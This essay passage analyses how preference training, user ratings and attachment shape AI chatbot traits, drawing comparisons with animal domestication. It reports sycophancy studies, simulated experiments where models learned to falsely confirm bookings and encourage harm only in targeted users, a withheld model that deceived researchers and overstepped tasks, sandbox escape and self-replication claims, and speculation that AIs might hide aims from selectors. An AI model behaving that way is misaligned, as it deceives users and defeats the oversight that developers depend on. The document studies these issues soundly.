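Finished objects are less helpful. Archaeologists found that prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, while those from California varied widely. They proposed that hunters in Nevada had copied successful or prestigious hunters, while those in California had adjusted their own designs by trial and error. A laboratory simulation showed that the two ways of learning can produce these patterns. But uniform arrowheads don't prove that people copied, because hunters who each found the same best design on their own would also make uniform ones.

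Research on teddy bears lacks commercial evidence. A manufacturer's old pattern books and sales ledgers would show how many bears of each design it sold, which designs it continued, and how each new pattern differed from the one before. Researchers could then calculate both terms of the Price equation for an actual company. Letters between the designers and the sales department might also show whether anyone had noticed the change in the bears' foreheads.

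## Trained AI systems: training experiments and reports from use

A toymaker who sees that one bear sells better than another can change next year's pattern. Companies that make AI chatbots do something similar on a larger scale. They collect many thousands of people's choices between answers and train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people chose.

One result may be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy. Sycophancy is a care-eliciting trait if it leads people to rate a chatbot highly, keep using it or campaign for it. As with dogs' eyebrows, having that effect doesn't show that the trait became common because of it. But unlike with the domestication of wolves, researchers can investigate the cause by training the same model twice with one difference and comparing the results.

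### How preference training works

A chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They usually then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training comes next. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores should predict how often people prefer answer a to answer b:

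P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. They try to maximise

average r − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a chatbot's behaviour. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). (They use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a weight of 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.) For a choice between two answers, this means that

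new odds = old odds × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

In an invented example, people show a chatbot their poems, and it replies with flattery half the time and fair criticism the other half. Raters prefer the flattering reply 55% of the time, which gives flattery a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4, and flattery rises from 50% to 88% of replies.

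Nobody asked for flattery. The raters had a slight taste for it, which they may not have noticed, and training turned this into a strong habit. How strong depends on the penalty and on how often the chatbot flattered people to begin with:

| Penalty weight β | From 50% flattery | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

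A chatbot that never flattered anyone before training would not do so at this optimum either, because multiplying zero odds by any number gives zero. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that, on factual questions, training has almost no sycophancy to amplify if the starting model assigns high probability to the right answer whatever the user believes.

They also prove, more generally, that the change in how often a chatbot does something equals the covariance, before training, between that behaviour and exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). This has the same form as the selection term of the Price equation. Flattery can therefore increase even if raters don't like it. If flattering replies also tend to be better written, and raters reward good writing, flattery will increase as a byproduct.

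Training can increase flattery even when flattering replies score lower on average. Suppose that every critical reply scores 0.5, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 2, so that flattery averages 0.2. With a β of 2, training reduces flattery from 50% to 48% of replies. With a β of 0.5, flattery rises to 70%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the rare high scores. Developers who checked only the average scores would expect flattery to fall in both cases.

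All this describes an optimum that real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments, in which answers that agreed with the user often received different rewards from answers that corrected the user. These differences changed the models' behaviour in every configuration the researchers tested.

### What the raters chose

The idea that raters favour agreement is several chatbot generations old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user merely questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

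To see whether people's choices could have encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an existing set of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed the probability that people would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The 55% preference in the invented example is therefore realistic in size.

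Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so the raters were not rewarding just flattery. Because the researchers only observed existing choices, agreeable answers may have been better in some way that the 23 features missed.

A second test used 266 misconceptions and the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time, but the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, though for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and a person who held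 the belief might have been harder to persuade.

The effects of training were less consistent. Claude 2 became more likely to go along with a user who attributed a poem to the wrong poet, one form of sycophancy, as it went through reinforcement learning. In this stage, developers train a model for reward. But this form of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a related model. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

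### When the habit appears

Testing a model after each stage of training is a better way to find the source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 versions of models from five families. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

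This is good evidence that models learn to back down in training after the base model stage. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences are responsible, because this later training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. A model might learn to back down by imitating polite, accommodating answers, even without any preference training.

Yao and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy consists of two behaviours with different origins. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide it into three hypothesised modes, which they studied in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes produced such similar text that a classifier given only the answers was right just 57.8% of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. If sycophancy is several traits, training could increase one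 and reduce another, which might explain some of the mixed results for Claude 2.

### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can also train on ratings from users, which are free to collect but come from the people the chatbot is flattering.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risks of training language models on user feedback, using other language models to simulate the users. The simulated users asked for therapy, help with bookings, advice about risky decisions or views on politics, and rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely did anything harmful in these conversations. In each round, they trained it to give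 more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking conversations, the software always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest they might not want to travel after all.

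In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This approach gets the most approval from such a group because the other 98% would have marked the encouragement down. The researchers had initially described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result did not depend on that description.

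Standard tests of sycophancy detected no difference between this model and the original. The tests measure average behaviour, and few of their questions would resemble messages from the targeted users.

Adding safety data to the training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations worked better, but it backfired in the booking task. The chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings and more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

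These experiments show that training can find and exploit a weakness that researchers have built into the feedback, but not how common that weakness is among real users. Williams and colleagues reply that it need not be common, because the model learned to exploit it even when only 2% of simulated users had it. That is a fair point about the risk, but real users with the weakness might be much harder for a model to identify than simulated users whose ratings follow a rule.

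### Warmth and its side effects

People may want a friendly chatbot without wanting one that agrees with their mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be friendly also makes it agree with users' mistakes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

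The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, with an average error rate 7.43 percentage points higher. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is a poor guide to the typical effect. The gap between the models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

The most useful control was a set of models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so training on the conversations did not in itself cause the errors. The warm models had not generally become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

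The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. If some rewrites also softened corrections, the models may have learned to do so directly from them. But telling three of the original models to be warm, without further training, had similar, though smaller and less consistent, effects.

The extra sycophancy was thus a byproduct of training for warmth. No rater compared answers in this experiment, and nobody chose the models that agreed with false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and tact often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns some of the other. Belyaev's foxes are a famous example of this kind of correlated change, though that experiment had a weaker control group.

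### How people respond to agreement

Much of this research counts how often a model agrees with a false claim. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that such work does not evaluate how people perceive the answers, even though flattery requires someone to flatter. This omission matters for any claim about selection, because selection depends on what people do in response to the answers.

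Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models a large collection of requests for advice and statements about harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

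They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

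People also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher, and in the live chats they said they were 13% more likely to return to the model with similar questions. Intending to return isn't the same as returning, but it is closer than a rating of one answer to the repeat use that keeps a product in business.

The comparison had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from people liking agreement and how much from their disliking criticism. Both might have the same effect on a company's sales.

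In one of the imagined disputes, the reply was also either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This difference in style did not significantly affect how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they expected to return to the chatbot, but approval of their behaviour affected both. If that holds more widely, a warm tone may do little to bring people back unless the chatbot also takes their side. However, participants read only one reply, about a problem that wasn't theirs, and tone might matter more after a month of conversations.

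### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them excessively. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

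OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes in unusual detail. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

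Users' approval also played a part in the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because its other evaluations looked good and the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. None of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Users' preferences may therefore have affected both how the model behaved and whether OpenAI released it widely, though none of the users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down was trying to make ChatGPT flatter people.

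This is the closest real case to the simulated experiments. The company had access to data that outsiders lack, but it called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. Its evidence that the model was sycophantic is much stronger than its evidence about the cause. To measure the effect of the ratings, it would need to train the same update again without them and compare the two versions.

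The trait did not last, either. Users had approved of the model in small tests, but OpenAI removed it a few days later, partly because of their feedback. People who prefer an answer in a quick comparison may stop preferring answers like it after a few days of use.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026.

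The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, reported that supporters of GPT-4o were still campaigning under the name Keep4o in October, eight months after the model was withdrawn. Some had used a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive to ask for it back. On 7 October one long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run it. He didn't ask for the training data or methods, and under his plan OpenAI would not have to run the model itself. He complained that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o as obsolete but still considered it valuable enough to withhold permanently.

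Businesses could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is ending too. OpenAI planned to shut off the earliest version on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the other versions.

GPT-4o's return in August 2025 is fairly direct evidence that people's attachment can keep an AI system in use, but much weaker evidence for the role of any particular trait. The supporter who wrote the October proposal praised how the model kept up with his jokes and tone in a live video conversation. Others may have valued its flattery, or simply been used to the model. The extreme version of April 2025 is unlikely to explain the attachment, because it was in general use for only a few days.

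The campaign also did not change GPT-4o. Keeping a model available preserves all its traits together, liked or not. Attachment would have selected a trait, in the sense of the four links, only if it made that trait more common in later models. This could have happened if, for instance, OpenAI trained a successor to sound more like GPT-4o in response to the protests. Showing this would require records of what the company changed and why, and a count of angry posts is a poor substitute for them.

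A later campaign shows that people's reasons can be mixed. OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes on 11 December. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks the company to preserve the older mode and the character of its nine voices, one of which it describes as "easygoing and versatile". It also says that customers depend on the older mode for work, education and accessibility, so a person may sign because they need a familiar interface, without feeling any affection for the voice.

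### Keeping models that nobody uses

Companies seldom destroy the models they retire. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that some retired models still run behind the scenes, and that at least one company stores its old models and interviews them before they leave service. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing models before retirement and recording any preferences they express about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

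Anthropic's reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and the possibility that models have welfare. This is care in a fairly literal sense, and users' attachment seems to have contributed to it. But the promise covers every released model, so it gives no advantage to the more appealing ones. Appeal could still affect which models a company releases, or which it continues to offer once it has a replacement.

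### Persona prompts that users copy

In 2025 some people began sharing texts that made chatbots behave in a particular way. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* dates this to about the start of April, when a wave of ChatGPT users reported that their AI had "awakened". Users also began publishing short prompts they had found online. Pasting one of these "seeds" into a chatbot tended to produce a similar persona, often one that talked a lot about spirals. OpenAI's sycophantic update came weeks after this began, so it can't have been the cause.

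Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, gathered many such cases. The human often came to regard the persona as a friend or romantic partner, and the two then began a project together, such as writing and sharing seeds. Lopez traced nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. People also moved them to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

A seed is a lot like a chain letter, and its persona could help it spread by asking users to share it. But Lopez's evidence is limited to what people chose to publish online, so it leaves out anyone who pasted a seed, found the result dull and stopped. Without counts of how often each version was copied, we can't tell whether the seeds that spread were the ones whose personas people became attached to.

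The personas' similarity doesn't prove copying either, because a model that has long, intimate conversations with thousands of people may produce much the same mystical character in many of them without any seed. That would be closer to Sperber's students, who all write the correct spelling because they already know it. Researchers could test this by having similar conversations with a fresh copy of the model, without a seed or stored memory of earlier chats, and counting how often the spirals appear.

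Calling the personas parasites implies that they spread at their users' expense. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines what the comparison would predict and acknowledges important differences from biological parasites. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that spreading the personas looks more like misguided altruism than parasitism, because the personas present themselves as conscious beings in a precarious position and people who spread them may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid.

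It could be both. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo is also doing what good parents do, and the cuckoo is a parasite because the feeding leaves the warbler worse off. To tell whether the personas are parasites, we would need to find out whether the people who spread them end up worse off. By Lopez's account, many cases appear to be benign.

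## Where the comparison with AI systems fails

Comparisons with cuckoos and chain letters can help to describe how a chatbot's manner spreads, but they also suggest conclusions about intent, survival and control that may not be true of AI. Dogs, flowers, memes and AI models change in quite different ways:

| | Dog | Flower | Meme | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, learned habits | Genes | Wording, tune, design | Weights, training data, methods, prompts |
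| What passes on | Genes | Genes | Whatever people copy or rebuild | Any of these, including what a model has learned |
| Who chooses | Breeders, owners, other dogs | Pollinators, growers | Readers, listeners, makers | Raters, users, developers |
| Speed of change | A year or more per generation | From about two months per generation | Minutes to decades | Seconds per training step, weeks or months per release |
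| How to reverse it | More breeding, or old stock if anyone kept it | More selection, or stored seed | Old copies, if people still want them | Saved weights, unless others have copies of the new ones |

A puppy gets its genes only from its parents, but a new AI model can reuse data and weights from its developer's earlier models and also use a method from a rival's published paper. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that lines of descent become tangled when companies share improvements freely. Developers can also replace a design with one built from scratch, so a new model may share almost everything with the previous one or very little besides the brand name.

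### Training changes a single model

Natural selection changes how common each variant is. Suppose 10 of 100 plants have a strong scent, and each of these leaves three seedlings while every other plant leaves one. In the next generation, 30 of 120 plants (25%) have the strong scent, though no plant's scent has changed.

Gradient training, the usual way to train an AI model, changes the numbers inside one model. Developers choose a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a target, and the program works out how to adjust each weight to reduce it. For a weight w, a loss L and a step size η,

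new w = w − η × dL/dw

Suppose a toy model has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope dL/dw is 2(w − 3), which is −4 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 1.4, then to 1.72, and on towards 3. The model with a weight of 1.4 turns into the one with a weight of 1.72 rather than competing with it, so no population is involved.

Selection can act on a useful variant only after it appears, whereas in AI training the gradient gives the direction of the next change. Drexler (2026) adds in *The Resource Frame* that even poor intermediate versions of a model contribute information to the final one, while an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations.

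The difference is smaller for a model's answers than for the model itself. Preference training makes highly rewarded answers more common, much as selection spreads plants that leave more seedlings. But answers don't reproduce; their probabilities change because training adjusts the weights towards a target that somebody chose.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the code for training a model to a genome, training to learning within one lifetime, and the trained model to how an adult thinks and acts. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what a human mind can.) Nothing in this comparison corresponds to evolution, because engineers wrote the code. If Byrnes is right, training a chatbot on users' approval is more like feeding a dog when it gazes at people during dinner than like breeding dogs with stronger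 brow muscles.

Byrnes also thought people were unlikely to build AGI through an automated search that does most of the design work and produces a mind its makers can't explain. That prediction now seems less accurate, because developers still understand only part of what happens inside the models they train.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the argument that AI will suddenly gain abilities much faster than training can supply them, just as humans gained abilities much faster than evolution could supply them. In his account, animals learn a great deal, but that learning dies with them, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the species. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of his post misleading about evolutionary history. Some animals copy habits from one another, so not all their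 learning is lost. But far more is lost than in AI, where a habit a model learned from a few users can pass to every copy of it and to any later model that starts from the same weights.

### What the developer intends

Even if users' choices gave a chatbot its appealing manner, the developer may also have intended it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should behave and why, and the company uses it in training. If training produces a trait that the developer specified in such a document, the trait is more like the upright comb that poultry judges required than the accidental differences between two flocks of sheep.

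A company may also want people to become attached to its AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that AI can readily supply affection and patience, which many people struggle to get from one another, and points to the rise of dedicated AI romantic partners. Customers of such products are presumably paying for attachment.

In an April 2026 paper on AI that could evolve, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that platforms may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people are still breeding the AI for their own ends. He compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as possible, where the harm comes from pursuing profit, not from blind evolution.

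Boudry is right about the profit, but a company can intend to make money without knowing which trait brings it in. Suppose it tries two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that people use for longer. If nobody asks why people use it longer, the company has unconsciously selected whatever made the difference. If it then learns that this version flatters people and keeps it for that reason, the selection has become methodical. Boudry counts the often unconscious decisions of thousands of medieval breeders as domestication, so human control of breeding doesn't imply that anyone planned the result.

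Outsiders can seldom tell which of these has happened. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its sycophantic update is consistent with an accident. When the company restored GPT-4o, it evidently knew that some customers wanted the model, but that doesn't show whether it had designed the model to make them attached to it. Better evidence would come from internal records of what the company asked its staff to build, what it measured and how it responded to the results.

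### What the model intends

A flower attracts bees without intending to because it can't form intentions. A model might be able to, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot attracts users unintentionally. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the therapy chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it, so its answers must have depended on information about the user. This falls well short of an intention to win approval, since a thermostat's behaviour also depends on information about the room.

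In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive people. He writes that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This definition fits deception by moths better than deception by people, because a man who lies about his age to get a discount is deceiving the cashier whether or not the discount helps him have children.

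Boudry's point about propagation also holds only if a model's conversations don't affect training. In the booking experiment, training on ratings made false confirmations more common. If a company trains its next model on conversations with the current one, answers that fool users could become more common in the new model.

Apparent intentions can also come from human writing. Drexler notes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, and can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. A chatbot that begs a user not to leave may just be continuing a kind of scene that is common in its training text. Drexler thinks developers can change these patterns more easily than they could change a drive that organised the whole system.

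Researchers could test whether an AI system pleads with intent by adapting the tests they use on begging dogs. They could also remove details that make the conversation resemble a film about a lonely robot and see whether the pleading stops. They can repeat the same conversation thousands of times with one detail changed, which isn't possible in experiments with dogs.

A model that passes such tests might still behave differently in rare situations. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry correctly answers that breeders worked this way for millennia. But a dog doesn't understand the breeder's criteria. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which understood how people were selecting it might hide its aims, but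 they reply that this scenario presupposes the selfishness that the evolutionary argument is supposed to explain.

Boudry also writes that today's systems will sit there impassively until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. This describes a chatbot better than it describes an agent with a long task to finish. One commenter on his essay said that a system running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human intervention. Such behaviour would be evidence that a system can pursue a task by means its developers didn't expect, but not that it wants people to care about it.

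### How attachment could affect the next model

People's love for a model doesn't show that it has evolved a drive to survive. *Instrumental succession* (2026) describes how natural selection gave animals goals that serve reproduction, and contrasts this with the engineered history of AI. Attachment could have a similar effect only if it changed later models by some definite route and the change favoured self-preservation in particular. Bees' preference for a strong scent, for example, selects for stronger scent in plants rather than a fear of death.

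Ratings are the route with the best evidence. If people give higher ratings to a model they like, and the developer uses those ratings to train its successor, the successor will produce more of whatever earned the high ratings. The experiments with simulated users are strong evidence that this can happen within one model over several rounds of training. OpenAI's sycophantic update is probably a real example. Ratings pass on a tendency to give certain answers, so the successor could inherit a model's jokes without inheriting anything that would help the old model stay in service.

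Revenue is a less direct route. Hendrycks (2023) observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that suppliers keep improving products that sell well and that competitors copy those products, as other companies did with TikTok's addictive short videos. An AI company could copy the manner of a popular chatbot. But customers pay for a whole product, and its maker can spend their money on a successor with a quite different character. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-4o, which many users loved, with a model that many of those users disliked. To show that revenue had selected a trait, we would need to know which trait kept customers paying and whether the company preserved it for that reason.

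A model can also influence its successors through text on the internet. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and some of this text entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behave like Sydney.

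This is suggestive, but that model might have produced a similar character anyway, because people were writing about unstable computers long before Bing Chat. Training the same model with and without the texts about Sydney would test this. Sydney is also a better example of attracting attention than of attracting affection. People shared its conversations partly because they were alarming, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent similar behaviour.

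A few developers have directly connected human support to reproduction. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment developed by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, in which each AI agent has its own cryptocurrency token. When the token's total valuation passes a threshold, the agent can "give birth" to two child agents, while unsuccessful agents die out. Buying a token can therefore help an agent reproduce, but the buyer may only expect the price to rise and not care about the agent.

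Outsiders can't trace any of these routes for most commercial models. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, reward models and other components. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, and list engagement and market performance among the pressures that could select its variants. Such records would also help researchers find out whether a trait that users liked in one model was copied into the next, and from where.

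Even a well-documented route would favour self-preservation only if models that tried to preserve themselves stayed in use longer or had more influence on their successors. In a speculative scenario, Hendrycks suggests one way this could happen. Some AI agents may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, which could lead governments to grant them a right not to be deactivated. The campaign for GPT-4o doesn't test this idea, because people could have become just as attached to a model that never mentioned its own future.

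### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can stop offering it, or never release it. Nobody can recall a breed of sheep from every farm, and although biologists can bring back old variants from stored seed or frozen yeast, that doesn't remove the new ones from the field.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor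 at working without human help.

Here the developer selected against deception, as Boudry and Friederich expected developers to do. How this affects later models depends on what caused the deception. A developer who discards a deceptive model but reuses its data and rewards may train another one, just as a breeder who rejects a snappy puppy but mates the same parents again may get another like it.

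Tests can also favour models whose faults they miss, much as hand-weeding favoured the barnyard grass that looked like rice. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports a general warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour traits that help to escape it. Boudry and Friederich reply that deception could evolve this way only if many generations of models were each slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. They may be right, but the rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence only about faults that OpenAI detected.

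User demand can make a model harder to withdraw. Protests from GPT-4o's users kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, while GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users to protest. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-4o completely if it had already published the model's weights.

An AI system that copies itself would be even harder to withdraw. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that the systems didn't evolve this ability. But if such copies varied in ways that affected how many further copies they made, natural selection could begin without anyone choosing which copies spread.

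### Competition between developers

Competition could weaken developers' control even if they would all prefer to keep it. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the basic conditions for natural selection. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses data and designs, so models can pass on their traits without reproducing.

He then argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, with or without selfish intent. In one of his examples, one AI agent is told not to break the law and another is told only not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and companies that use agents like it will tend to gain on their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a disadvantage, and companies that resist the pressure to replace people to eventually lose out to those that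 don't.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets these conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and many breeds became meek and obedient. They accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. This is a good reply to the claim that selection as such favours selfishness, but it is less reassuring about what a particular buyer might select for. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs, and say that a military could breed AI systems to be lethal.

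They also define domestication by who controls reproduction, a criterion that Lord and colleagues reject. Taken literally, the definition Lord and colleagues prefer could include AI systems that copied themselves against everyone's wishes, because those systems would depend on computers that people built. So calling AI domesticated doesn't settle whether people control it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. They say animal breeders selected for traits that don't affect control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people or escape. They overstate the contrast, because Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, which affects how easily people can control them. But the worry about intelligence remains. Boudry points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.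 That is weak reassurance, since a chess program chooses only moves in a game, while an AI agent may have access to email, money and other computers.

They also disagree about how close existing systems are to evolving without human control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, AI agents rewrite their own code and produce offspring. Müller and colleagues say that techniques like this are moving closer to an open ecosystem. Boudry replies that which agents reproduce still depends mainly on coding tests that people chose. He contrasts this with Tierra, where parasites evolved among small programs that competed for memory and processing time without human selection. He seems to be right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, though its designers could loosen the selection criteria much faster than a wild animal could evolve.

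*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was in a sense an interruption, but a small one, since the company had already launched three other models that month, according to Gangwar.

### What still carries over

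Small preferences can accumulate in AI as they do in a flock of sheep. In the earlier example, one round of preference training with a penalty weight β of 1 raises flattery from 50% of replies to 55%, which multiplies its odds by about 1.22. If the developer trains each new model from the last one in the same way, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 7.4, and flattery reaches 88%. A single round with a β of 0.1 has the same effect. A developer can therefore strengthen a trait by changing one number, while a breeder usually has to wait for the next generation. The developer can also stop the accumulation by starting again from an earlier model or by rewarding accuracy more.

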